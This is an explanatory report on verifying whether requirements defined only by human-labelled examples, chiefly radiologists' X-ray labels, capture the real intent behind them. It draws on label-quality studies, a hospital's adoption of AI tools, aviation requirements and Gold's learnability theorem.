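# Requirements stated only through observed human behaviour, and how to verify that they capture the real intent

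## When the only requirement is to match what people do

A chest X-ray classifier is a program that takes an X-ray image and returns the name of a finding, such as "pneumonia" or "normal". Engineers usually build one by collecting images that radiologists have read, each with a short recorded answer called a label, and adjusting the program until its answers agree with the labels. The only requirement is to agree with the radiologists, and nobody writes down what pneumonia looks like or what the hospital wants the answers for.

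In data-first systems, collected examples define the task in place of a written description. This approach suits work that people do well but explain badly, such as reading scans or driving. It is also used for systems built on large language models. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026), a paper on the software development life cycle, describes teams that encode their requirements directly as "golden datasets" (inputs paired with approved answers), scoring rubrics and pass thresholds.

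The hospital wanted lung disease found early enough to treat, but the evidence available for approving the classifier is how often it agrees with radiologists. Suppose the radiologists missed a faint tumour in 20 patients out of 1,000. A classifier that reproduces every label scores 100% but misses the same 20 tumours, while one that catches all 20 and otherwise matches the labels scores 98%. The hospital therefore needs other evidence that a classifier finds disease early enough to treat.

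### Intent, requirement and specification

The intent, meaning the purpose a requirement should serve, is to find disease early enough to treat it. A requirement is a statement of what a system must do, and it can be written down or, as with the X-rays, implied by examples. A specification is a requirement precise enough to build a system from or check one against. For the classifier, a folder of labelled images has to serve as both requirement and specification, but it contains no statement of the intent.

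Engineers distinguish verification, which establishes that a system meets its stated requirement, from validation, which establishes that the requirement serves the intent. *Product Validation*, part of NASA's systems engineering guidance, describes verification as producing evidence for every "shall" statement in the requirements document, and validation as confirming that the system does what its users expect in the place where they will use it. NASA's *Distinctions between Product Verification and Product Validation* points out that the procedures can look much the same even though their objectives differ fundamentally. Running the classifier on 1,000 stored images and counting matches with the labels is verification, while checking its results on the same images against which patients turned out to be ill is a start on validation.

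A product can meet its stated requirements and still fail to serve its intended purpose. To prevent this, NASA recommends mostly early work: describing thoroughly how people will operate the system, planning clearly how to involve them, and talking often with everyone who has a stake in the result. A team that starts from a folder of labelled images can skip all of this and still produce a classifier that runs.

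In ordinary English "verify" covers both checks, and researchers use it that way too. In *On Specifying for Trustworthiness*, Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues (2022) worry that it is hard to establish whether "the real intent behind a requirement can be verified". In NASA's vocabulary that is mostly a question about validation. The wider sense is the useful one for data-first systems, because anyone who wants to know whether the classifier captures the hospital's intent needs to know both whether it agrees with the radiologists and whether that agreement is good enough.

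### Asking what a written rule is for

Written requirements can also lose their intent, and engineers have a practice for catching this. In his 2019 blog post *The importance of intent*, Rob Ashmore, a fellow of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, gives an example from aviation. Thrust reversers redirect an aircraft's engine thrust forwards to slow it after landing. Using them in the air is catastrophic, so the requirement is that they be available only while the aircraft is on the ground. Programmers can't code "on the ground" directly, so the team might fit a weight-on-wheels switch to each main undercarriage strut and have the system report "on ground" when both switches give a signal.

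That rule fails if a switch breaks, and the intent includes aircraft with faults. The team might then also accept a signal from one switch if the wheel beside it is turning above some speed. But the intent includes bad weather as well. In a crosswind an aircraft can land banked, with its weight on one strut, and on a wet runway the wheels can aquaplane and hardly turn. The team finds each new case by asking what the rule is for, and would never have found these cases from the words "on the ground" alone.

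Ashmore names no accident, but a real one was similar to this example. On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain while banked to the right. Its reversers could deploy only when the shock absorbers on both main landing gears were compressed. According to the *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994), the right gear touched down 770 metres along the runway, and the recorder registered the left gear nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. Until then the reversers stayed locked, and the crew could not override the lock. The ground spoilers, wing panels that help to slow the aircraft, had an alternative condition based on wheel speed, rather like Ashmore's, but it did not release them in time either. The aircraft ran off the end of the 2,800-metre runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment,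 and two people died.

The locking logic was one of several causes. The commission also found that the crew had flown the approach about 20 knots fast because of reported windshear, had not reacted to a strong tailwind, and had carried on braking when they could have taken off again. Still, O'Reilly's *Reliability requirements*, an extract from a software engineering textbook, reports that the braking system ran according to its specification and that the control system contained no errors, so the software passed verification.

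In the Warsaw case, the requirement "only on the ground" forbade deploying reversers in the air but did not require them to deploy on the ground. A reverser that never deployed would satisfy it. Everybody involved presumably knew that pilots need reversers to stop, but this was too obvious to write down.

Ashmore then applies the same habit to machine learning, asking how the training data represents the cases on such a list and how the verification activities address them. These questions can be hard to answer confidently, because data on some failures is difficult and sometimes unethical to collect. A hospital's list could include patients who cannot stand for the X-ray, images from a new scanner, and disease that is only faintly visible. But Ashmore's engineers had a written requirement to examine, while the X-ray team has none and must first find out from people what the readings are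 for.

### The claim that requirements now arrive as behaviour

Abeywickrama and colleagues wrote a research roadmap after a September 2021 workshop of the UK's Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme. The roadmap lists ten open problems, and the sixth is how to establish the "environmental properties and real intent behind requirements" when organisations govern autonomous systems.

"Environmental properties" needs some unpacking, and the clearest account is older. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, starts from the observation that customers want something to happen in the world, while a computer can act only on whatever it is connected to. Someone who presses a lift button wants the lift to come. The computer can switch a motor and read some sensors, and that is all. It succeeds because of facts about the lift that hold whatever the computer does, for instance that a rising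 car halts eight inches after the motor stops. Jackson writes the relation as

E, S ⊢ R

where R is the requirement (the lift comes), S is the specification (when to switch the motor) and E is the set of facts about the environment. If E is true and the machine satisfies S, then R follows. If E is false, the machine can satisfy S perfectly and the lift still stops in the wrong place.

The X-ray classifier fits the same scheme, but awkwardly. R is that the hospital finds disease in time. S is that the program gives each image the label a radiologist would have given it. E must then contain everything that connects the two: that radiologists' labels track disease closely enough, that next year's images resemble the collected ones, and that doctors will act on the program's output as they acted on a colleague's. Nobody in the project had to write E down to get the classifier working. Jackson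 also warns that E must describe the world as it will be once the machine is running, and that human habits and skills are hard to predict. This warning matters more here than it does with lifts.

The central observation of the roadmap by Abeywickrama and colleagues is that data-first systems, which their developers update continuously, are becoming more common, and that some have no task requirement beyond a "fit to observed human behaviour". In their radiology example, the system is judged by whether it matches what an expert says. The journal version of January 2024 is worded more strongly. It says that the requirements sometimes *cannot* be stated explicitly, and that developers have a set of instances of human behaviour instead. It also specifies that the radiology model has only a high-level label to match, without the radiologist's causal theory or justification.

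If nobody has stated a requirement, interviews and patience might still produce a written version, but if nobody can state it, every check has to work from behaviour alone. The roadmap's own discussion of healthcare supports only the claim that nobody has stated it. Historically, experts have not codified what they know, and the features they rely on are ambiguous and vary from one expert to another. This makes codifying their knowledge hard, but doesn't show that it is impossible.

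The roadmap's other claim is that existing workflows depend on humans interpreting rules, so when a machine takes over the same decisions, gaps that people used to fill may become visible and disrupt the work. For example, the UK Highway Code tells a driver who has overtaken to return to the left promptly, but without "cutting in" on the other vehicle. Learners spend hours with an instructor finding out what that means, and the driving test partly checks that new drivers interpret such rules in the same way. The roadmap also describes a warehouse robot whose specification requires it never to hit a wall. Software that builds a controller automatically from that specification reports that no controller can exist, because the specification doesn't state that walls stay still, which nobody would think to tell a person.

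In Jackson's terms, the person who did the interpreting was part of E, so replacing that person changes E even if the new machine produces the same labels.

The roadmap leaves open how much disruption follows in practice. It is a list of research problems drawn up by people who work on them, with illustrations but no measurements. *Requirements Nobody Wrote Down* (Ferreira, Steinmacher and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at how requirements go unrecorded. It studies a project to sort more than 60,000 proposals from Brazilian citizens by theme. From 43 project documents and interviews with six participants, the researchers reconstructed 95 requirements and criteria, of which the team had formally recorded only 40%. At the outset, no requirement specified whose themes the software should use. When the team asked for a vocabulary, someone suggested a government taxonomy, which was first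 a point of comparison and later became the standard for judging the output. The taxonomy was official, but its language was far from what citizens used. The project accepted the results without a shared threshold or a check on whether they were useful in practice.

This is a single project, and the lead author worked on it. But its purpose went largely unrecorded even though customers answered questions throughout, and a team that inherits an archive of old X-ray readings starts with less information.

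### What a "positive example" is

The journal version calls the instances of human behaviour "positive examples", meaning records of behaviour that the developers take as correct. The term can mislead in medicine, where a positive result means that the disease is present. A radiologist's correct reading of "normal" on a healthy chest is as much a positive example as a correct reading of "pneumonia" on an infected one.

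Under that definition, we take the examples as correct even when people made mistakes. If a radiologist missed a tumour and recorded the scan as "normal", the mistake goes into the collection as a positive example, and nothing distinguishes it from the correct ones.

*From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the roadmap, starts from the premise that learning from data leaves the specification incomplete, and uses failures to find out what is missing. The team put an automated braking system in a driving simulator and varied the pedestrians and the weather. The car failed to brake properly in some scenes with small children, with people crossing from left to right, and with poor weather. For each failure, the team can change the system, make the requirement more precise, or write down an unstated assumption, such as that the car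 should not be driving in extreme fog.

Searching for failures is sensible, but it needs a requirement that exists independently of the data. A collision is a failure whatever the training examples contain. If a classifier's only requirement is to match radiologists, the only possible failure is a disagreement with them. A more thorough search will find more disagreements, including those where the classifier was right.

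### Where the intent can get lost

The intent can be lost at any of the three steps between the hospital's purpose and the finished classifier, but the agreement score covers only the last step.

**From purpose to behaviour.** Radiologists do what the hospital wants only imperfectly, because they miss things and differ from one another. They missed the 20 tumours at this step, before anyone collected any data. A program that copies their behaviour faithfully also copies their errors, and a perfect score hides them.

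**From behaviour to label.** A radiologist may hesitate, compare an image with last year's, or suggest another scan in six weeks, but the database records only a one-word label. The label is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something harder to record. Jackson describes people mistaking a proxy for the real thing during the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A control panel showed that a valve was shut when it was open, because the indicator was wired to the electromagnet that worked the valve and showed only whether the current was on or off.

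The learned rule is the mapping from images to answers that the trained program follows, and nobody chooses it directly. Training pushes the program towards any rule that gives the right labels on the collected images, including shortcuts that rely on a feature unrelated to the disease. Abeywickrama and colleagues point to programs for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays that learned such shortcuts. An agreement score can reveal a shortcut only if the test images break the link between the irrelevant feature and the label. Images from the same hospitals as the training set usually keep that link, so the score stays high until the classifier is used on patients from somewhere else.

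## What a radiologist's label records and what it leaves out

A radiologist reading a chest X-ray in a hospital usually has more information than the image, such as earlier films of the same patient, a clinical history or a question from the doctor who ordered the scan. The radiologist writes a report with a "Findings" section that describes the image and an "Impression" section that sums up what matters. Labelling hundreds of thousands of images by hand is expensive, so dataset builders often extract the labels from these reports.

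The labels in CheXpert, a public collection of 224,316 chest X-rays from Stanford, come from a rule-based program that reads only the Impression section of each radiologist's report. The program marks each condition on a fixed list as positive, negative or uncertain, or leaves it blank if that section doesn't mention it. People who need yes-or-no labels usually count a blank as a no.

*VisualCheXbert* (Jain, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) compared labels taken from radiology reports with labels taken from the images themselves, using 500 CheXpert cases. One radiologist labelled the Impression sections of the reports without seeing the images, while five others labelled the images without seeing the reports, and the majority decided each label. Agreement was measured with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Averaged over eight labels, kappa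 was between 0.31 and 0.43, depending on how the researchers counted "uncertain" answers.

Some of this disagreement came from the instructions. The radiologist labelling reports was supposed to mark only the most specific condition and leave broader ones blank, while those labelling images marked everything they saw. In other cases, the label left out context or uncertainty. In intensive care, where patients have repeated X-rays, radiologists often don't mention an enlarged heart unless it has changed, and the blank then becomes a "no". Another report noted "decreased pulmonary edema" (less fluid in the lungs) compared with an earlier film. The panel of five radiologists didn't have an earlier film and labelled the image negative. A third report mentioned a "possible" small collection of fluid beside the lung. The report was labelled simply positive, the panel labelled the image negative,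 and a radiologist who reviewed the case called it borderline.

Labels taken from reports miss what the radiologist saw but had no reason to write down, while labelling from the images alone leaves out anything the radiologist knew from other sources.

*Labelling imaging datasets on the basis of neuroradiology reports* (Wood, Kafiabadi et al., 2020) compared labels taken from reports with labels taken from the scans themselves in 500 head MRI cases at King's College Hospital in London. When scans were labelled only as normal or abnormal, the report labels caught 98.7% of the abnormal scans (sensitivity) and correctly identified 96.6% of the normal ones (specificity). Sensitivity for particular findings was uneven, at 97.9% for masses such as tumours and 94.4% for acute stroke, but 69.2% for bleeding and 60% for abnormalities outside the skull.

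In most of the missed cases, the report didn't mention the finding. Radiologists write for whoever requested the scan. They may mention slight brain shrinkage to a neurologist who is worried about dementia, but leave it out for a surgeon who asks about an aneurysm. After tumour surgery, the report will almost always say whether the tumour has come back, but may cover the effects of radiotherapy only by saying that everything else is stable. Wood and colleagues add that some omissions are real mistakes, because a radiologist who has found one or two abnormalities may stop looking. But many of these reports told their readers what they needed to know. The label records what a report mentions, but not the purpose that determined what the radiologist included.

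*Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports* (2019) describes the opposite error. Of 1,000 chest X-rays, 194 had a report labelled abnormal although radiologists reviewing the image found nothing wrong. For pneumonia, the label in this report's running example, Cheplygina, Damgaard and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations*, found little or no agreement beyond chance between the report-derived labels of a widely used US collection and later expert reviews of the same images. They suggest that this is because diagnosing pneumonia takes clinical information that an X-ray doesn't contain. If they are right, a classifier given only the image has to reproduce a judgement from part of the evidence behind it.

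Labels also tend to leave out doubt. For *Ran Score* (2026), a method of grading machine-written radiology reports, six chest radiologists labelled 450 reports, and the researchers excluded the uncertain cases because in practice doubt leads to more tests instead of a firm classification. That is a fair description of practice, but the exclusion means the dataset doesn't record when radiologists were uncertain.

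### Five tools at one hospital

The difference between a label and a judgement became a practical problem for a large US hospital in 2019. For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021), Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf spent 11 months following 23 radiologists with management duties as they decided whether to adopt five diagnostic tools. The researchers sat in on 31 evaluation meetings and held 22 formal interviews.

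The managers first looked at the tools' published accuracy, mostly the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that a tool ranks a randomly chosen diseased case above a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The managers then asked who had produced the labels, and trusted labels from experienced specialists more than those from novices. All five tools looked good enough to try on the hospital's own patients.

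| Tool | Reported score | Developers' labels | Labels in the hospital's pilot | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour outlines on MRI | 0.79, 0.91 and 0.84 for three tumour regions | Outlines by one of four experts, revised by a neuroradiologist | One senior neuroradiologist | Went forward |
| Bone age from a child's hand X-ray | 0.989 for matching experts within 12 months | Average of three paediatric radiologists | Average of two paediatric radiologists | Went forward |
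| Chest X-ray triage | 0.90 to 0.97 for 13 diseases, 0.85 for another | Four radiologists | Consensus of two chest radiologists | Went forward |
| Cancer on mammograms | 0.93, which was 0.11 above radiologists | Biopsy within 120 days | Mostly one breast radiologist | Unclear |
| Cancer on breast ultrasound | 0.88, about 0.05 above radiologists | Biopsy, or diagnosis after one year | Mostly one radiologist, with biopsy or three-month follow-up for some | Unclear |

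All five tools did worse in the pilots than the managers expected. One manager complained that the brain tool's outline took in half the scalp and left out important parts of the tumour. Lebovitz and colleagues report reactions like this rather than scores, so it's hard to judge how far the tools fell short. For the breast tools, it's also hard to tell whether the tool or the radiologist was wrong. The developers had relied largely on biopsies, while the hospital relied on one radiologist's opinion for most cases, so a disagreement in the pilot could have been the radiologist's mistake. One manager said of the mammogram tool that both sides had often been wrong.

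After considering who had made the labels, the managers looked for an explanation in how they were made. In the mammogram study, the human readers had worked without the patients' earlier images, so that people and software would judge the same input. A manager called this "not even close to real practice", and radiologists regard skipping the earlier images as malpractice. *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2023), a later article for managers, lists what readers of a mammogram normally use: changes over several appointments, ultrasound and 3D images, a physical examination, age, family history, and extra scans if they are still unsure.

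The 2021 paper says the mammogram tool's labels came from biopsies, but the article, which appears to describe the same tool, says its developers tested it against a panel's readings of single mammograms. Either way, the tool beat radiologists who were working without most of their usual evidence.

Lebovitz and colleagues explain the managers' discovery with an old distinction from the study of expertise, between know-what and know-how. Know-what is knowledge that people can state and record, such as a diagnosis. Know-how is the practised skill they use to reach it, such as knowing when to pull up last year's films, ask for another view or ring a colleague. The labels recorded the radiologists' know-what, and the accuracy scores measured how well each tool reproduced it. In daily work, radiologists judge each other largely on know-how. A radiologist sued over a missed diagnosis defends the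 case by showing that the reading followed proper practice.

Where a biopsy can settle the matter, it seems that software doesn't have to work the way a radiologist does, provided that its answers are right. A tool trained on biopsies might well find things that radiologists miss. But a biopsy can't establish a child's bone age or exactly where the edge of a tumour lies on a scan. In such cases, the care that went into the answer is most of the evidence that it is a good one, and a label doesn't record that care.

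Oddly, the managers went ahead with the bone age and brain tumour tools, which had no outside standard, but hesitated over the two that had biopsy results to check against. They thought the existing ways of measuring bone age and tumours were poor enough for even a flawed tool to help, and they hoped to save time, although the pilots hadn't measured speed. They couldn't name a benefit of the breast cancer tool that justified the risk, and the ultrasound tool seemed likely to slow them down because someone had to draw boxes around each lesion. According to the 2023 article, the hospital decided to build its own breast cancer tool with better labels.

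The chest tool had the clearest purpose, which was to move urgent cases up the queue. Radiologists would still read every image, so the managers could accept false alarms as long as the tool didn't miss urgent patients. To suit this purpose, they relabelled an enlarged heart from "abnormal" to "normal" for the pilot, which changed how many cases would move up the queue. Nobody had changed their mind about what the X-rays showed. Somebody had asked what the hospital wanted the labels for, and the right label depended on the answer.

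### Scoring against a reader who makes mistakes

In this report's first example, the radiologists' only errors were missed tumours. Real radiologists also raise false alarms, and the two kinds of error together distort a score more than either does alone.

Suppose one radiologist labels scans from 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have cancer, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. The radiologist finds 80 of the cancers and misses 20. Of the 900 healthy patients, the radiologist correctly labels 855 as normal and wrongly labels 45 as having cancer. A perfect detector's output would differ from the labels on those 65 errors, so it would match 935 of the 1,000 labels.

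| Program | Labels matched | Cancers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect detector | 935 | 0 | 0 |
| Exact copy of the radiologist | 1,000 | 20 | 45 |
| Copy that misses 20 more cancers | 980 | 40 | 45 |

The program in the last row misses 40% of cancers and still scores well above the perfect detector. Other measures based on the labels are also misleading. The radiologist called 125 scans positive, and the perfect detector flags only 80 of those, so anyone who trusted the labels would report its sensitivity as 64% and count 20 real cancers it found as false alarms.

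*What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) describes the same gap between matching labels and being right in the analysis of bone marrow samples, where trained specialists disagree about individual cells often enough to change some diagnoses.

### Cases that divide the experts

When several radiologists read the same image, we can see where they disagree. In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) calculate how that disagreement affects scores. Suppose three of five radiologists label an image "yes", two label it "no", and the majority answer becomes the label. Another radiologist with the same tendencies has a 3 in 5 chance of matching it. On a set of such images, a competent radiologist should score about 60%, and someone tossing a coin should score 50%. If nine out of ten experts agree, the radiologist should score 90%,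 while the coin toss should still score 50%. Images that split the experts are therefore of little use for distinguishing skill from guessing.

The researchers tested this on the same 500 CheXpert images, scoring three more radiologists and several general-purpose AI models against the five-radiologist majority. The three radiologists averaged 63% accuracy where the five had split three to two, which was close to the prediction, and 95% where the five were unanimous. The models' weaknesses showed up mainly on the unanimous images. For tubes, pacemakers and other devices, Gemini 3 trailed the radiologists by 5 percentage points on the split images (62% against 67%) and by 26 on the unanimous ones (72% against 98%). Newer models have since replaced Gemini 3, but the problem would affect them too because it lies in the scoring.

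The paper's enlarged-heart example is less solid. Gemini 3 looks almost as good as the radiologists overall and much worse on the unanimous images, but only about six of those images showed an enlarged heart. Elangovan and colleagues also cite dermatology work by Stutz and colleagues, who found that ignoring label uncertainty makes models look better than they are.

They advise reporting scores separately for each level of agreement among radiologists. This would expose a weak model, but unanimous cases are often the easy ones, and a hospital that wants to catch disease early cares a great deal about faint tumours that radiologists disagree about.

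Disagreement over labels can also change whether a tool appears to help people. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) asked 51 secondary school students to look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, once with a deliberately imperfect AI assistant and once without. When the students' answers were scored against the labels in the public archive that supplied the images, the assistant raised accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%, a statistically significant gain. The researchers then had a radiologist and two trainees grade the same knees. This panel put 23 of the 50 in the doubtful grade between healthy and arthritic. On the remaining 27, the assistant raised accuracy from 78.4% to 80.8%, which was not statistically significant in the main analysis.

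Dropping the doubtful knees explains much of the change, since the archive's own labels gave a similarly weak result on the remaining 27 images. The researchers therefore also analysed all 50, counting the doubtful knees first as healthy and then as arthritic, and found no significant benefit either way. Most of the original gain had come from the 23 doubtful images. The panel couldn't say what the right answer was for these knees, but the assistant had learned from the archive's labels and moved students towards them.

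### Whether a panel solves the problem

People usually respond to these problems by having several radiologists read each case, taking the majority view and sending disputes to a senior colleague. When readers' errors are independent, voting reduces them. Three radiologists like the one in the example would together miss about 10 of the 100 cancers instead of 20 and raise about 7 false alarms instead of 45. Five would miss about 6 cancers and raise about 1 false alarm.

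These figures assume that readers make mistakes independently. If the 20 missed cancers are instead too faint for any radiologist to see on this kind of scan, a panel of any size will unanimously miss all 20. Sorting the cases by agreement would then rank those 20 labels among the most reliable in the dataset. Real panels presumably fall somewhere between these two extremes, but votes alone can't show where, because agreement looks the same whether the readers are right or wrong.

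Readers can make the same errors because they lack the same information. CheXpert's five radiologists all worked without histories or earlier films, so another five working under the same conditions would not have known that the fluid in the lungs was decreasing. Readers can also make the same errors because they share habits. Wood and colleagues had a neurologist and a trainee radiologist label the same reports, and the two agreed with a kappa of 0.64, which researchers commonly call substantial. Yet the trainee identified only 64.4% of the findings that specialist neuroradiologists had recorded.

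Elangovan and colleagues point out that when a third doctor adjudicates between two who disagree, this adds one more opinion, and a different third doctor might have decided the other way. In a study by Baltay and colleagues, three readers agreed only slightly before they met, with a kappa of 0.18 on the full grading scale. They settled their differences by discussion, and sometimes gave different final grades to images that had started with identical sets of ratings. They also tended to grade higher than the archive, so the researchers don't claim that the panel was right and the archive wrong.

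For reasons like these, current reporting guidance recommends the term "reference standard" over "ground truth" when labels may be uncertain. A reference standard is whatever an evaluation treats as the right answer. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (2026) notes this recommendation and adds that who sits on a panel and how it resolves disputes can change the measured performance of the system under test. Another option is to record the spread of opinion instead of taking a vote, for example that 60% of readers said "yes". This keeps the uncertainty that a one-word label leaves out, but a cancer that nobody saw would still be recorded as 0%.

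### Asking the patient instead

Radiologists can also share an error because they all use the same scale. The knee grades that divided Baltay's panel come from the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, a 0-to-4 scale that doctors developed decades ago in white British populations. In the US, Black patients report more knee pain than other patients whose X-rays have the same grade. The extra pain may come from outside the knee, for example from stress, or from something in the knee that the scale leaves out.

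In 2021 a team of computer scientists, economists and health researchers published a way of testing this. They used X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, the same archive that Baltay and colleagues later drew on, which also holds patients' answers to a questionnaire about knee pain. They trained a neural network to predict each patient's pain score from the X-ray, rather than mainly to reproduce the radiologists' grades. The scores run from 0 to 100, with lower numbers meaning worse pain. The team also trained the network to predict the grade and 18 other features that radiologists had recorded, which was meant to steer it towards medically meaningful parts of the image. The network learned from 25,049 X-rays of 2,877 patients, and the team tested it on 11,320 X-rays of 1,295 others.

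Among the test patients, Black patients' pain scores were on average 10.6 points worse than those of other patients. Adjusting for the radiologists' grades reduced the gap to 9.7 points, which means the grades explained 9% of it. Adjusting for the network's predictions instead reduced it to 6.1 points, so they explained 43%. The network's predictions also explained more of the gap than the grades did for patients with lower incomes (32% versus 16%) and for those without a college degree (30% versus 8%).

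The network predicted pain better than the grades did within each racial group, which suggests that it was not just inferring race from the image and predicting pain from that. The researchers also found no sign that it was using marks or artefacts in the images as a shortcut. The network explained less of the racial gap in pain when it was trained without Black patients, at 2.3 times as much as the grades did, compared with an average of 4.9 times for mixed training sets of the same size.

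Having more radiologists grade these knees would have made the grades more consistent, but the scale would still have left out something patients could feel. This omission may also have affected their treatment, since patients with higher grades are more likely to get a knee replacement. The researchers estimated that using the network's score to judge severity would double the share of Black patients' knees potentially eligible for surgery, from 11% to 22%.

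But reported pain is also a proxy, and a loose one. The network accounted for only 16% of the variation in pain between knees, compared with 10% for the grades, and the researchers couldn't say which features of the knee it was using. They also didn't test whether patients would do better if surgeons followed its scores, which would take a trial.

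## Why examples of correct behaviour fit many different rules

Suppose every X-ray in a hospital's archive had the right label and a classifier reproduced them all. The labels still wouldn't determine what the classifier does with the next patient, because many rules give the same answers on the archive and different answers elsewhere. If every image is either "pneumonia" or "normal", there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways to label 10 images from outside the archive, and for each way, some rule produces those labels and also fits the archive perfectly. Adding those 10 images to the archive with their correct labels would still leave 1,024 possible ways to label another 10.

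The problem is worse when the records contain only correct behaviour. If every car in the recordings of a street travels at between 20 and 29 mph, the limit could be 30, or it could be 40 on a road that is usually busy. A rule that allows any speed fits the recordings too. Gavran (2022) met this problem in *Planning and Specification Problems for Multi-Robot Systems, Powered by Formal Methods* when inferring formal rules for robots from correct runs alone. The smallest formula that accepts every correct run is "true", which accepts everything. At the other extreme, a rule that allows only the exact runs on record fits just as well.

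### Gold's theorem

In 1967 E. Mark Gold published a mathematical answer to whether unlimited data would help. Gold partly wanted to understand how children learn a language, since they hear mostly correct sentences and seldom find out which ones are wrong. *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) describes a child who comes to think English also allows "Kicked Mary the boy". Every correct sentence the child hears is compatible with that mistake, so hearing more of them won't correct it.

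In Gold's model a language is a set of sentences, though it could equally be a set of permitted driving manoeuvres. The learner has a list of candidate languages, one of which is the target. It receives an endless stream of sentences from the target, in any order and with repeats, that includes every sentence of the target at least once. After each sentence the learner guesses a language. It *identifies the target in the limit* if, from some point on, all its guesses are correct. It needn't know when it has reached that point, and nobody tells it whether a guess is right. A class of languages is identifiable if a single learner succeeds on every language in the class, whatever order the sentences come in.

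These conditions favour the learner, because the data contain no mistakes and the learner has unlimited memory and computing power. Gold nevertheless proved that no learner can identify a class containing every finite language and at least one infinite one. The regular languages, which a machine with fixed memory can recognise, form such a class, and so do larger classes containing them.

Johnson gives the proof for a chain of ever larger languages, and whole numbers make it concrete. Let the candidates be {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, plus the set of all positive whole numbers. Take any learner and build a stream to trick it:

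1. Show it the number 1 again and again until it guesses {1}.
2. Then show it 1 and 2 in rotation until it guesses {1, 2}.
3. Carry on in the same way, adding the next number each time it guesses the current set.

If the learner gets stuck at some stage, it has failed on a finite set. This includes a learner that guesses "all whole numbers" early and keeps that guess. If it never gets stuck, every whole number eventually appears in the stream, so the target was the infinite set, and the learner never settled on it. Either way, there is a candidate it can't learn.

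Johnson wrote the article because cognitive scientists kept misreading this result. The difficulty comes from how the candidate languages overlap, not from how complex each one is. If there is only one candidate, a learner can name it without any data, however complex it is. An infinite class is also easy if no two of its languages share a sentence, because the first sentence identifies the language. Johnson also corrects the idea that the theorem applies only to learners with no preconceptions. A preference for simple or narrow rules can change which language a learner fails on, but the learner will still fail on at least one as long as the class stays the same.

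### When correct examples are enough

In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly which classes a learner can identify. Every language L in the class must have a *tell-tale*, a finite set T of sentences from L such that no smaller candidate also contains them all. In symbols, no L′ in the class satisfies

T ⊆ L′ ⊊ L

Once every sentence in the tell-tale T has appeared, the learner can safely guess L. If the true language isn't contained in L, a sentence outside L will eventually appear and reveal the mistake. No sentence would reveal it if the true language were a smaller one inside L, but the tell-tale rules this out. A computer program also needs a way to find the tell-tales, and *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) notes that their existence alone isn't sufficient.

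In the class "multiples of 1", "multiples of 2", "multiples of 3" and so on, the number 6 is a tell-tale for the multiples of 6, because the only other candidates that contain 6 are the multiples of 1, 2 and 3, which are all larger sets. A learner can guess the multiples of the greatest common divisor of the numbers seen so far. If the correct set is the multiples of 6, this guess will be right by the time 6 appears.

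*A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Tewari, 2025) gives a simple class of sets that no learner can reliably identify from examples of their members. The class contains the set of all integers and, for each integer, the set of all integers except that one. Any finite set of examples leaves out some integer, so it also fits "all integers except that one". The full set therefore has no tell-tale, which is a finite set of examples that rules out every smaller set in the class. Similarly, suppose doctors were right to send home every patient in a set of records, and none of those patients had a collapsed lung. The records fit the rule "send everyone home", but they also fit "send everyone home except patients with a collapsed lung".

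The problem is easier if the learner can keep a short list of guesses. Charikar and colleagues show that two guesses are enough for the class above. One is always "all integers". The other is "all except the first integer that hasn't appeared", with the integers checked in a fixed order. If the class also includes sets that leave out two integers, the learner needs three guesses, and for some classes no fixed number is enough. A hospital would still have to choose one rule from the list to run.

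Charikar and colleagues explain that if a class isn't identifiable, drawing the sentences at random from an unknown distribution doesn't make it so. For any learner, there is some target and some distribution for which the chance of a wrong guess doesn't shrink to zero. A particular integer may be so rare that the learner can infer very little from its absence in a long stream.

Richer records can help. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (2026) describes a result by Peng and colleagues, who gave the learner each sentence along with a trace of the computation that accepts it. With these traces, even the regular languages and the larger classes above them become identifiable. The nearest equivalent in radiology would be a record of how the radiologist reached each reading, which a one-word label omits. The comparison is loose because a radiologist's account, unlike a computation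 trace, isn't exact.

### Producing correct behaviour and checking it

A system can behave correctly even if nobody has identified the rule. In 2024, Kleinberg and Mullainathan kept Gold's stream of correct examples but asked the learner only to produce new sentences that belong to the target. *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (2026) notes that this is possible for every countable family of languages, while identification is possible only for very restricted families. In the example with one missing integer, the learner can keep producing larger and larger numbers that haven't appeared yet. It eventually passes the missing integer without having to identify it.

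This is encouraging for anyone building a system, but checking one is harder. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, studied a detector that must decide whether a language model ever produces false statements. They proved that if the detector learns only from correct statements, its task is exactly as hard as Gold's, so it can succeed only on classes that a learner could identify. If it also receives incorrect statements labelled as incorrect, detection becomes possible for every countable class.

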